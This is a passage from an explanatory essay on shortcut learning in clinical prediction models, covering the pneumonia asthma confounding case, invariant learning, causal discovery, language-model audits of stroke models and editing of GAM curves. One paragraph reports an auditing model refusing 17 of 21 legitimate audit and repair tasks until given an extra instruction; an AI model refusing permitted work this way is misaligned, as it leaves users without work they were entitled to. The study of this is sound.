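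But the person who chooses $Z$ doesn't have to know what the shortcut is. In another test, the task was to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was misleadingly correlated with gender. The algorithm received no gender labels, only seven other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its accuracy on the worst test set was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training.

### Other hospitals and later years

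In the asthma example, suppose a second hospital gives intensive care to only half of its asthmatics. In world A, 5% of them die there too. In world B, 15% do, halfway between 5% and 25%. A data analyst with no medical training could notice the higher death rate, but explaining it is harder. Asthma might protect people after all, and the second hospital might admit only the most severe cases. To attribute the difference to intensive care, the analyst has to assume that the two hospitals' patients are comparable.

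*From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a test based on this kind of comparison. It explicitly assumes that an environment may change the distribution of the inputs but not the mechanism that produces the outcome. This is plausible for X-ray machines that leave different marks on a scan, but less so for treatment, because better hospital care directly changes the risk of death. A hospital label then fails ZIN's first condition, and even a real cause such as age may look unstable.

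Comparing hospitals also fails if they all have the same shortcut. The pneumonia patients came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, but if all 78 treated asthmatics aggressively, asthma would predict survival equally well at each one, and a method that selects stable features would keep it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a linear model with normally distributed noise. In that model, if the spurious features relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features.

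Differences between environments matter more than their number. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm had to find the 4 genuine inputs among 20, the rest of which were misleading. When the environments were nearly alike, it found 20% of the genuine inputs, about what random guessing would achieve. When the environments differed more, it found all of them. They also give a theoretical reason to expect that some problems of this kind would take an impractical amount of computing even with enough data, though it depends on an unproved assumption about the difficulty of a related problem.

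Data from a later period can be used in the same way as data from another hospital. Caruana advises developers to compare a model's graphs with graphs from other years. Lengerich and colleagues' comparison for blood urea nitrogen pointed to better treatment only if we assume that the disease itself had not changed. If hospitals had treated these patients the same way throughout, the graphs would have matched and the comparison would not have revealed any effect of treatment.

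Deploying the model would produce data that differ between the two worlds. Suppose the hospital sends 20 asthmatics home. In world A it should expect one death, and the chance of four or more is below 2%. In world B it should expect five. Anyone counting deaths in world B would soon notice the problem, but by then about four people would have died unnecessarily.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial would be the most direct way to tell the two worlds apart. Researchers could randomly assign asthmatics to intensive care or care at home. In world A, 5% of each group would die. In world B, 5% would die in intensive care and 25% at home. With about 50 patients in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in world B.

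If researchers randomly assigned all kinds of pneumonia patients to hospital or home and recorded the usual 46 inputs, they would see the extra deaths among asthmatics at home, along with any similar effect of chest pain or lung disease, provided the trial was large enough. They would not need to know how asthma affects the lungs, or even to suspect asthma. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that only medical experts can expose a treatment effect.

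The analyst does use one fact from outside the trial's table, that chance decided which treatment each patient received. A spreadsheet of trial results can look exactly like one from cases in which doctors chose the treatment. The analyst trusts the comparison because of what the researchers did before they collected the data.

The obstacle is ethical, because in world B about 12 of the 50 asthmatics sent home would die, compared with two or three of those in intensive care. Caruana and colleagues say that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care to obtain data without this kind of bias. Cooper and colleagues wanted researchers to validate the pneumonia models "preferably through randomized trials" before anyone used them to keep patients at home. A trial limited to patients whom doctors already consider safe at home would be easier to justify, but it would leave out the asthmatics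 and so miss the effect.

### Causal discovery

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer which variables influence which from the data alone. If they succeeded, this section's argument would be wrong. The pneumonia project tried one, the PC algorithm. It tests which variables become independent once others are held fixed, and returns all the causal graphs that fit the pattern of independence.

Cooper and colleagues describe the graphs in such a set as "statistically (but not causally) indistinguishable". They note that any of these graphs can be used to predict deaths, but that the choice of graph matters for predicting what a treatment would do, which is the question that separates world A from world B. The two processes in the ZIN example would be in the same set, since in both $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the outcome is known.

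Some of the results on the pneumonia data also indicated hidden variables. Treatment is an obvious candidate, but so is any aspect of a patient's illness that the 46 inputs missed, and the results did not identify which. The team could not turn those results into a complete causal model and instead used the algorithm to choose nine inputs for a logistic regression.

The PC algorithm also assumes "faithfulness", which means that two variables are independent in the data only if the causal graph makes them so, not because two effects happen to cancel. Medical treatment can violate this assumption by cancelling out the added risk from a disease. If intensive care in world B prevented 56% of asthmatics' deaths instead of 80%, their recorded risk would be 25% × 0.44 = 11%, the same as everyone else's. The algorithm would find no link between asthma and death, and a GAM would show an asthma effect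 of zero. A doctor who read every graph would see nothing to question, even though an asthmatic sent home would still face a 25% risk.

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses faithfulness to answer the ZIN theorem. Its method needs neither environment labels nor prior knowledge of the causal graph. It searches the ordinary inputs for ones that are independent of the outcome and uses those as $Z$. Under faithfulness, an input independent of the outcome can't be one of its effects, and the paper uses this to prove that ZIN's first condition holds.

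This removes the need for someone to pick $Z$, but the method still requires inputs that are unrelated to the outcome and reveal a change in every spurious feature. The two-feature example contains no such input, so the method can't be applied there. Tan and colleagues have replaced knowledge of a particular dataset with general assumptions about all datasets of a certain kind. That is a gain if the assumptions hold, but the table can't fully confirm that they do.

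### Automatic warnings

Software can flag suspicious shapes without knowledge of a particular disease, as Lengerich and colleagues' tests for sudden jumps do. According to Caruana's slides, jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". Interpreting jumps this way still requires knowledge about the world, because it combines the belief that bodies change smoothly with the fact that people like to set rules at round numbers. A programmer can write this knowledge down once and apply it to every hospital. But tests for jumps cannot flag asthma, because a yes-or-no input has no curve in which a jump could appear.

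*Navigating Shortcuts* finds that many other automatic detectors rely on similar assumptions, either that shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features or that the data include a minority of cases without the shortcut. The first assumption often holds for images, where a coloured patch is easier to learn than the outline of a bird. But in a hospital table, age is easy to learn and also predicts death well, so a detector that flagged every easily learned feature would flag age. The second assumption fails in world B because every asthmatic in the records received intensive care.

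### Who can supply the missing knowledge?

The two-worlds argument proves that some shortcuts can't be recognised from the table alone. But recognising them doesn't always require expertise in the subject. A hospital label, a later year's death count or the record of a coin toss can each supply the missing information, and a statistician could use any of them. Zech and colleagues exposed the X-ray shortcut mainly by testing their network on a third hospital's scans.

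Some of the most useful facts for recognising a shortcut are about how the data were recorded. Cooper and colleagues explain that each clinical measurement in the pneumonia data is the most abnormal one from the patient's first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone has only the readings taken on arrival, so the model learned from information the doctor would not yet have. They also report that the data count patients transferred to another hospital as alive. If hospitals often transferred people with a certain condition to specialist centres, the condition would seem to protect them even if many died after the move. A lung specialist would not necessarily know either fact without reading the database's manual.

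Subject experts can often supply an explanation before anyone collects more data. The pneumonia team's doctors did this in conversation, at no risk to patients. A nurse, a written treatment protocol or perhaps a language model trained on medical texts could have supplied the same fact. Experts can also say which comparisons are worth making, which matters when a table has thousands of columns and a hospital can investigate only a few.

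Doctors' explanations still need checking. Early care, for example, was only a suspected explanation for the findings on chest pain and lung disease. A doctor's experience can also have the same gaps as the records. A doctor who has only seen asthmatics in intensive care has seen 5% of them die, the same rate as in the model's data. But the doctor also knows that these patients were in intensive care, and knows whatever other doctors and researchers have learned about asthmatics who were not.

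## Can language models supply that knowledge?

Large language models learn from text that includes medical journals, textbooks and treatment guidelines, so they might encode facts that a table of patient data leaves out. They can also go through a model with thousands of terms, which no doctor has time to do. If they can detect shortcuts in a GAM's graphs, readable models become more useful. But if they can also detect shortcuts by querying a black box, readable models lose part of their advantage.

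### GPT-4 and the pneumonia graphs

Caruana's group tried the first approach in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023). They trained an EBM on the pneumonia records and gave its graphs to OpenAI's GPT-4 one at a time. They wrote each graph as a list of intervals, with the curve's height and margin of error in each. Such a list describes an EBM's curves exactly because they consist of flat steps. The researchers told GPT-4 to watch for abnormal patterns and had it summarise the surprises in each graph. They then gave it all the summaries and asked for a ranking.

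The model's additive form made this possible. As text, the whole model came to 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and GPT-4 could take in only about 32,000 at once. The longest single graph had 2,345. Because a GAM adds its terms, GPT-4 could read each graph separately and combine the results without approximation. A neural network has no such separate terms. The researchers could have used SHAP graphs of a black box instead, but they point out that GPT-4 would then have been describing an approximation. The size limit matters less now because later language models accept much longer texts. A drawback of reading one graph at a time is that a shortcut spread over several overlapping columns appears only as several small terms.

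GPT-4 identified some of the patterns that the threshold study had reported. It described the fall in risk above a creatinine level of 5 as counterintuitive and suggested that either very few patients had such high levels or these patients "receive more aggressive or specialized care".

Some of its other answers were poor. It ranked the finding that risk falls as blood pressure rises among the main surprises, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. When asked about the average risk of a patient aged 82, it converted the age term of 0.29 directly into a probability of 57.2%, and the paper presents this as correct. But the term has to be added to the baseline first. With the 10% average risk from the 2015 model, the log-odds are −2.197 + 0.29 = −1.907, which is a probability of about 13%. The paper's longest list of surprises covers 13 inputs, all continuous measurements,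 and does not include asthma.

GPT-4 may also have been repeating what others had written. The pneumonia records have never been public, but several papers describe models trained on them. When the researchers asked the older GPT-3.5 to list the surprises in a pneumonia model without showing it the model, it invented five and explained each one. GPT-4 replied to the same question that it could not see any graphs.

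In a follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 read graphs. It gave the right height for 64 of 75 points and identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs, while GPT-3.5 got 3 of the heights and 9 of the jumps right. They also swapped "male" and "female" in a model of who survived the *Titanic*, to see whether GPT-4 would repeat the known history instead of describing the graph. GPT-4 described the altered graph and called the result counterintuitive.

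Neither paper shows how often GPT-4 would catch a real shortcut. The researchers did not plant false patterns, count the ones GPT-4 missed, or use new patients' data to check the patterns it flagged as surprising. The 2023 paper's title mentions repairs, but the researchers did not carry one out. One clinician rated one answer, about creatinine, as accurate and potentially useful. Bordt and colleagues describe such answers as hypotheses that human experts have to verify.

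### An audit of 32 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang reported a test in which they knew the right answers. They used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s and recorded 25 facts about each on entry. They trained logistic regressions, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks on the patients who entered before April 1995, with one model of each kind predicting death within six months and another predicting "death or dependency" at six months. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 on later patients, so the readable models were as accurate as the black boxes.

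Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function $\delta$ to its log-odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

- **Subgroup:** $\delta$ was −1 for a group such as women with a particular stroke syndrome. This would lower a 21.5% risk of death, the average among later patients, to about 9%.
- **Reversal:** $\delta$ turned a known risk factor around. If the factor adds $e$ to the log-odds, then $\delta = -2e$ changes its effect to $-e$. One copy treated old age as protective.
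- **Step:** $\delta$ was +1 or −1 above an arbitrary cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had no access to graphs, coefficients or weights, but could write code that ran a model on invented patients and returned the predictions. The prompt specified the kind of model being audited and included instructions to produce a formula that reproduced the model, a list of problems, and a list of relationships that doctors would not expect. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which ones had a planted flaw. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code.

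It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this is effectively 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It listed the planted flaw as the first problem in 68 of those 69 runs.

| Kind of model | Flawed models caught | Problems reported per run | Fit of GPT-6 Astra's formula ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 of 6 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
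| EBM | 6 of 6 | 22.5 | 0.990 |
| Boosted trees | 6 of 6 | 19.0 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 6 of 6 | 4.1 | 0.941 |

The one miss was in a logistic regression for death, where Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest reversal, from 0.29 to −0.29, while the others reversed effects of at least 0.44. Two queries that differ only in that input are enough to measure the effect exactly, so GPT-6 Astra probably saw that it was negative, or could have, and did not object. The table also contains a stroke syndrome that often includes visuospatial disorder, so a small negative weight could look like a correction for the overlap. Someone reading the coefficients would have faced the same ambiguity.

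An auditor did not need a readable form of these models to find a flaw. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the people who looked at explanations of dog-breed networks, but it could design its own experiments, while they had only fixed explanations. The study doesn't show whether a readable form would have helped, because GPT-6 Astra never saw the EBMs' graphs or the regressions' coefficients. It found 23 of the 24 flaws without them, so graphs could hardly have improved detection, but they might have reduced the number of false reports.

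The formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote were accurate but long, with an average $R^2$ of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms. A formula that the researchers fitted themselves had an average $R^2$ of 0.959 with 42 terms. A doctor could not take in 128 terms at a glance, so a formula can describe a black box accurately and still be hard to read.

An ordinary script written by Liu and Yang did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at finding the flaws. The script queried the models for the three kinds of flaw and found all 24. Liu and Yang knew what to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of ten established risk factors for a bad outcome after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and the search procedure itself. But for the reversals, it supplied only knowledge that a stroke doctor could write down in a few minutes.

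### Trivial reports and false ones

The planted flaws were a small part of what GPT-6 Astra reported. It listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. The main check was set in advance. To pass it, a reported step or subgroup needed an average size of at least 0.25 in the model's log-odds. Liu and Yang, who set the check, expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did.

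Of the 655 failed reports, 412 described a real effect in the model that was too small to pass. Nearly all of these were steps in the EBMs and boosted trees, with a median size of 0.15, which would raise a 10% risk to 11.4%. Another 79 were true of at least 5% of patients but not on average. The program could not find the remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, in the model at all.

EBMs produced the most reports because their curves are made of small steps. This drawback would affect human readers too, since the same steps appear in the graphs. Logistic regression, which is also readable, produced the fewest reports, so readability itself was not the cause.

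The length of a list was also a poor indicator of whether a model had a planted flaw. Lists averaged 17.3 problems for the eight original models and 10.0 for the flawed copies. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on original models. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those runs, and in 11 it was not in the model. A hospital with a sound model would therefore usually receive a reported problem to investigate. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

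The study's "clean" models were the original ones, in which nobody had planted a flaw. They could still contain shortcuts, such as confounded effects like the one for asthma, because they learned from real patients, whose doctors chose most of their care. If GPT-6 Astra pointed one out, the study's scoring could not count it as a correct answer.

Liu and Yang tested whether the unexpected relationships held in later patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 for the original models, and 68 of them (11%) held, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. A standard regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. Among the relationships that also passed a test on the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30% of the scan's held. Nearly all the distinct relationships that survived from GPT-6 Astra's list were also on the scan's list.

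This test can identify noise but not a confounded effect. The asthma effect would have passed as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics the same way. Some of the 68 relationships that held could be shortcuts if a hospital used them to decide whom to treat.

### Flaws that a model learns from its data

The planted flaws were easier to recognise than many shortcuts would be. They were large, and the prompt described the three kinds of problem to report, though it didn't mention that any had been planted. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the study doesn't show what a language model would find without this description. The flaws were also inserted into the finished models' output, whereas a real shortcut comes from the training data and fits in with everything else the model has learned.

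Anyone who knows medicine can object to a reversed risk factor because it contradicts the textbooks, but a confounded effect may be consistent with them. In the earlier example, a lung disease that hospitals treat early has a coefficient of +3, although it adds 8 points of risk without early treatment. An auditor who knows that lung disease is dangerous would see nothing wrong with the +3.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, includes one flaw that a network learned from its data. Liu and Yang simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65 by 3.0 in log-odds. This imitates a hospital that misses deaths because families take dying patients home. A neural network trained on these records gave the women a log-odds of death 1.60 lower than a network trained on correct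 records did. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it found the group with almost exactly the right boundaries in all six attempts, three with the network's weights and three with only its predictions.

When GPT-6 Astra could run code, access to the weights made no measurable difference in the rest of the study either. It recovered a planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. Without code, it had to work from weights printed in the prompt. It succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it recovered an interaction in only one of three runs. These results show that experiments on a model can replace inspection of its parts, but they don't establish how a GAM's graphs would compare, because a list of weights is not a readable model.

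GPT-6 Astra's search method limits what finding the farmers shows about shortcuts. It fitted an additive model to the network's predictions and searched for groups whose predicted risk differed from the additive model's estimate. Women farmers would stand out in the same way if they really did survive more often. By the two-worlds argument, no amount of querying can distinguish a recording error from a real difference if both produce the same records. The method would also miss the asthma effect, because an additive model has its own term for asthma and would fit the effect. An auditor can catch that effect only by looking at its direction and questioning whether it is right.

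GPT-6 Astra's refusals included a similar objection. With a one-sentence default instruction and no ability to run code, the model declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to audit or repair a network, partly on the grounds that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference to compare it with. Liu and Yang agree that its arguments were mathematically correct, but say that it answered a different question from the one asked. When they added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible reference and continue, the refusals stopped. A hospital that uses such an instruction should remember that the model has chosen a reference that the data may not support.

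### Do language models choose the same confounders as experts?

To doubt a plausible effect, an auditor needs to know what else could have produced it. Researchers have tested whether language models can supply this knowledge by asking them for confounders and comparing their answers with experts' lists.

Early results were discouraging. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) tested language models on a heart-disease trial in which some patients did not take their pills. Experts had spent decades working out which factors were confounders, meaning that they influence both taking the pills and dying. With one style of question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 80–86% of the experts' choices as confounders, but also 65–74% of the factors the experts had rejected. At the midpoints of those ranges, a "yes" from Claude would raise the probability that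 a factor is a confounder from 50% to only about 54%. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options altered the results for 37% of the factors with Claude and 66% with GPT-4o.

Results for newer models vary widely. *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, a conference abstract by Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk from May 2026, compared models' answers with a list of 28 confounders from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical treatments. Claude Opus 4.5 named 25 of them (89%), but its precision was only 43% because it included factors that the institute had excluded, such as insurance status. Gemini 3 named 43% of the list. The general-purpose models fabricated 22% of their citations overall. A specialised system limited to regulatory databases also named 89% of the list and included none of the excluded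 factors, but it appears to belong to the company that employs all three researchers.

Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge*, asked GPT-4o and o1 to draw causal graphs for a study of statins and heart disease. All 15 graphs left out race, and some included citations to papers that do not exist. The researchers judged how complete each graph was by comparing it with the inputs to a standard risk score. Those inputs predict heart disease but need not influence who takes statins, so leaving one out of a graph is not always an error. The researchers conclude that language models can help with brainstorming but can't replace an expert's judgement.

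The comparison most favourable to language models set a lower standard. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*, Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues had four language models and three human teams draw causal graphs for the effect of steroids on deaths from COVID-19. Three clinicians rated each arrow from 0 (implausible) to 3 (strong evidence) without knowing who had drawn it. The language models' arrows averaged 2.37 and the teams' 2.38. But the teams had no formal training in causal inference, and three of the researchers work for the company whose software the teams used.

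Ahsen and colleagues also used each graph to estimate the effect from hospital records, and compared the estimates with the results of a large randomised trial. The best language model's graph produced repeated estimates that fell within the trial's margins of error 62.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best team's graph and 59.7% for a graph that adjusted only for age. Clinicians found the larger graphs plausible, but the extra knowledge in them barely improved the estimates.

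All of these studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, are about a year old, so current models may well do better. Experts' lists are also an imperfect standard, since experts can be wrong and can disagree.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

The missing factor in the asthma case was not in the table. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) asked four language models to suggest unrecorded confounders for four published medical studies. The researchers themselves judged all four models' suggestions plausible, but they had no expert list to compare them with.

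They also asked the language models to calculate the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

and for a ratio below 1 one first takes the inverse. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got all 11 values right, while DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23.

The same formula gives an E-value of about 1.8 for the asthma effect. In the EBM, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, which is close to a risk ratio of 0.8 because only about one patient in ten died. The formula uses the inverse of that ratio, 1.25. An unrecorded factor that was 1.8 times as common among asthmatics, and that divided the risk of death by 1.8, could produce the entire effect. Intensive care could plausibly be that strong a confounder, but it would have to be stronger still to hide a real danger from asthma.

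The calculation shows that such a factor is possible, but not that it exists. Judging whether it exists requires facts about real patients, and language models are unreliable on such facts when they answer from memory. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the models' statistics about real populations with large surveys and found that the models were consistently and substantially wrong.

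A language model can instead look for the facts in documents. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5-mini reads each patient's chart and draws a causal graph for that patient, with 14 factors on average. The model must support its output with quotes from the chart, and people check the graphs against the patient's timeline. The system splits the work into five steps because, according to the paper, earlier research had shown a single prompt to be accurate only for graphs of up to five factors in well-understood settings.

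A system of this kind might have helped the pneumonia project more than general knowledge about asthma would have. If the hospitals' charts had been available, it could have looked up when each asthmatic arrived and whether they went to intensive care. That would have shown whether asthmatics got earlier and more aggressive treatment.

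## What does editing or constraining the model achieve?

Once a doctor has explained why the asthma effect is misleading, someone still has to correct the model. Advocates of interpretable models say these are easier to correct because a person can change the faulty part and leave the rest alone.

### Changing a fitted model

The simplest change to a GAM is to delete a term by setting it to zero for everyone. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

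An editor can also change part of a curve. One remedy for the doubtful fall in pneumonia risk above the age of 100 is to hold the curve level from there onwards. Another is to make it monotonic, which here means that it never falls as age rises. A method called isotonic regression finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to ages with more patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 patients in their nineties have an age term of 0.50 and 10 patients over 100 have a term of 0.10. The method gives both groups their weighted average:

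$$\frac{400 \times 0.50 + 10 \times 0.10}{410} = 0.49$$

The term for the oldest patients rises by 0.39, while the term for the larger group barely changes. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, a guide to the open-source software for training EBMs, shows how to make this kind of change to an age curve with a single command.

Deleting a rule from a rule list has less obvious effects, because the cases it covered pass down to the later rules. Without its first rule, which covers men aged 18 to 20, the Florida list would still flag those men with more than three prior offences but clear the others.

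### Dropping the column and retraining

A developer could instead remove the asthma column and train the model again. This seems more thorough, but it can bring the shortcut back under another name. Consider a linear model with two standardised inputs, asthma and inhaler use, which have a correlation of 0.8. Trained on both, the model gives asthma a coefficient of −1 and inhaler use a coefficient of 0. If the developer drops asthma, the new coefficient for inhaler use is

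$$0 + (-1) \times 0.8 = -0.8$$

| | Asthma | Inhaler use |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on both inputs | −1 | 0 |
| Asthma dropped, model retrained | none | −0.8 |
| Model trained on both inputs, asthma then set to zero | 0 | 0 |

The model retrained without the asthma column keeps 64% of the variance of the asthma effect (0.8 squared), and a reader has to find it in a column about inhalers. Editing avoids this because the asthma column is present during training and absorbs the effect. In his slides, Caruana therefore tells developers to keep suspicious inputs, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and edit it afterwards.

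Statisticians call the problem omitted-variable bias, and it also affects attempts to make models ignore race or sex. *Fairway* (2020) reports that removing these columns from five datasets left measures of bias almost unchanged. In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) found that removing the sensitive column helped somewhat, but that training the model with it and then giving everyone the same value in it helped more. They prove that the second method gives the most accurate model that meets their definition of fairness, provided the sensitive input does not change how the model ranks people on everything else. A GAM meets this condition if the sensitive input has no pairwise terms.

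Editing works less well when training has spread the effect over several columns. In the linear example, suppose the training objective adds 0.5 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error. Asthma then gets a coefficient of −0.53 and inhaler use gets −0.25. Setting the asthma coefficient to zero removes only part of the effect, because the −0.25 remains. This is still better than dropping the asthma column before training, which would give inhaler use −0.53 under the same penalty.

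### Why a safer model can score worse

Neither method shows how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care. In the earlier example of world B, deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk for asthmatics from 5% to about 11%, the same as for other patients. Their true risk at home is 25%. To match it, an editor has to set the term to +0.99 in log-odds, using information from outside the data.

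The next table gives the average logistic loss for asthmatics under each version of the term. Lower is better.

| Asthma term | Predicted risk | Loss on hospital records (5% die) | Loss if asthmatics stay at home (25% die) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.85 | 5% | 0.199 | 0.787 |
| Deleted, 0 | 11% | 0.221 | 0.639 |
| Redrawn, +0.99 | 25% | 0.343 | 0.562 |

The uncorrected model scores higher on the hospital's records because the held-out patients received the same care as the training patients. The corrected model is still the better one for the decision the hospital faces.

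The deletion also worsens calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk have the outcome. The model now predicts 110 deaths per 1,000 asthmatics, but the records contain 50. A routine check would indicate that it overestimates their risk, although it still underestimates the risk for patients at home by more than half. Ghili and colleagues acknowledge that no method for preventing other inputs from acting as proxies for a sensitive one, including their own, satisfies calibration.

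The overall loss of accuracy can still be small. When Ghili and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, their method lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 82.4%. Predicting the more common answer for everyone would have been 75.6% accurate.

A drop in accuracy does not prove that an edit was right, because deleting a genuine effect also lowers accuracy. An editor can use accuracy scores to detect accidental damage, but judging whether the edit made the model safer requires data from the setting where people will use it.

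### What clinicians did with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool for editing a GAM's curves in a web browser without writing code. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line through it, make it monotonic or delete it. The tool then recalculates the model's accuracy, either for everyone or only for the people affected by the edit. It also lists the other inputs on which those people differ most from the rest, which could help an editor find a column such as inhaler use.

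A physician on a research team with Caruana edited a model trained on 26,564 children to predict whether a child should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so it would not make these children seem healthier than they were. Predicted risk also fell at very low blood pressures, where many readings were probably errors. The physician raised it there too, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer sick children.

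For fast breathing, the physician chose the monotonic tool over a straight line, which would have erased a useful plateau in the curve. The plateau was at moderately high breathing rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis. These children rarely need treatment for sepsis.

The team also edited the pneumonia model. They held the age curve level above age 100, which affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. This edit made the model wrongly flag two more survivors, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. They also replaced the sudden rise in risk at age 87 with a gradual one from 81, and set the asthma term to zero. Wang and colleagues call the asthma edit conservative because asthmatics may have an above-average risk, and say more experiments are needed to decide whether to go further.

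These cases show that physicians can turn an objection into a precise change to the model within one meeting, but not that patients benefit. Wang and colleagues called accuracy on training and test data "a secondary metric" and planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

### An inspection of 85 terms

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, measured how removing parts of a model affected its scores. They trained an EBM on 15,589 stays at a German university hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting its 80 curves and five pairwise terms, and removed 18 of the 85.

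The table also includes PR-AUC, a score that suits rare outcomes because it is higher when a model finds the few positive cases without many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.06 here.

| Version | Curves | Pairwise terms | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding pairwise terms | 80 | 0 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| As inspected | 80 | 5 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After inspection | 67 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

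The first row suggests that the performance gain Hegselmann and colleagues attribute to the inspection came from removing the pairwise terms. Those terms had made the model worse, and the team could also have rejected them by comparing scores automatically. Removing the 13 curves barely changed the AUC and lowered the PR-AUC by less than its usual variation between training runs.

The clinicians found at least one clear fault. Five of the curves they removed were for a blood-clotting test. Histograms of the data showed that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so the old curves no longer applied to new patients. But the most common reason for removal, given for 10 of the 18 terms, was that nobody could interpret them, and such terms may still be correct.

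### Monotonic constraints

Developers can also put domain knowledge into a model before training. For example, a lender can require that predicted risk never falls as the number of missed payments rises. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) added such constraints to three widely used boosted-tree systems, which are black boxes, and compared each with an unconstrained version on five credit datasets. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9% of its value, which would take an AUC of 0.800 to about 0.777. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets, and the largest losses were on smaller datasets with many constrained inputs.

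The study measures how much constraints reduce performance, but does not test whether they remove shortcuts. Koklev chose each constraint's direction from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked it against the training data, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. This is a sensible way to avoid false constraints, but it could miss a treatment effect. A developer who used this method on the pneumonia data might leave asthma unconstrained because the records contradict the doctors' judgment.

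A constraint on one input can also push a shortcut into another. In *Monotone models*, a public discussion between InterpretML's users and developers, Garve asked for monotonic constraints during training. Caruana replied that if a dataset contains two copies of an input and the developer constrains only one, the model will use the other to undo the constraint. The same thing happens in the linear example if the developer forbids a negative coefficient for asthma. Training then sets the asthma coefficient to 0 and the inhaler-use coefficient to −0.8, just as it would if the asthma column were dropped.

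Caruana noted that this happens with every learning method but is easier to see in a readable model. InterpretML's developers later added the option to constrain a model during training, but they still recommend editing it afterwards in almost all cases. They make an exception when a relationship is certain to be monotonic, as in some physical systems. Caruana also agreed with a user in a regulated industry that training constraints work best when every input has to be monotonic, because then no unconstrained column can reverse the rule.

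### Radiologists' marks on mammograms

A mammogram has no column that a developer could constrain, so *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) used drawings instead. Its neural network classifies the edge of a breast lump by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images, called prototypes. A spiky edge often indicates cancer. The network shows which prototypes it used and where it found a match. Its layers are too complex to read in full, so it is interpretable in a looser sense than a GAM.

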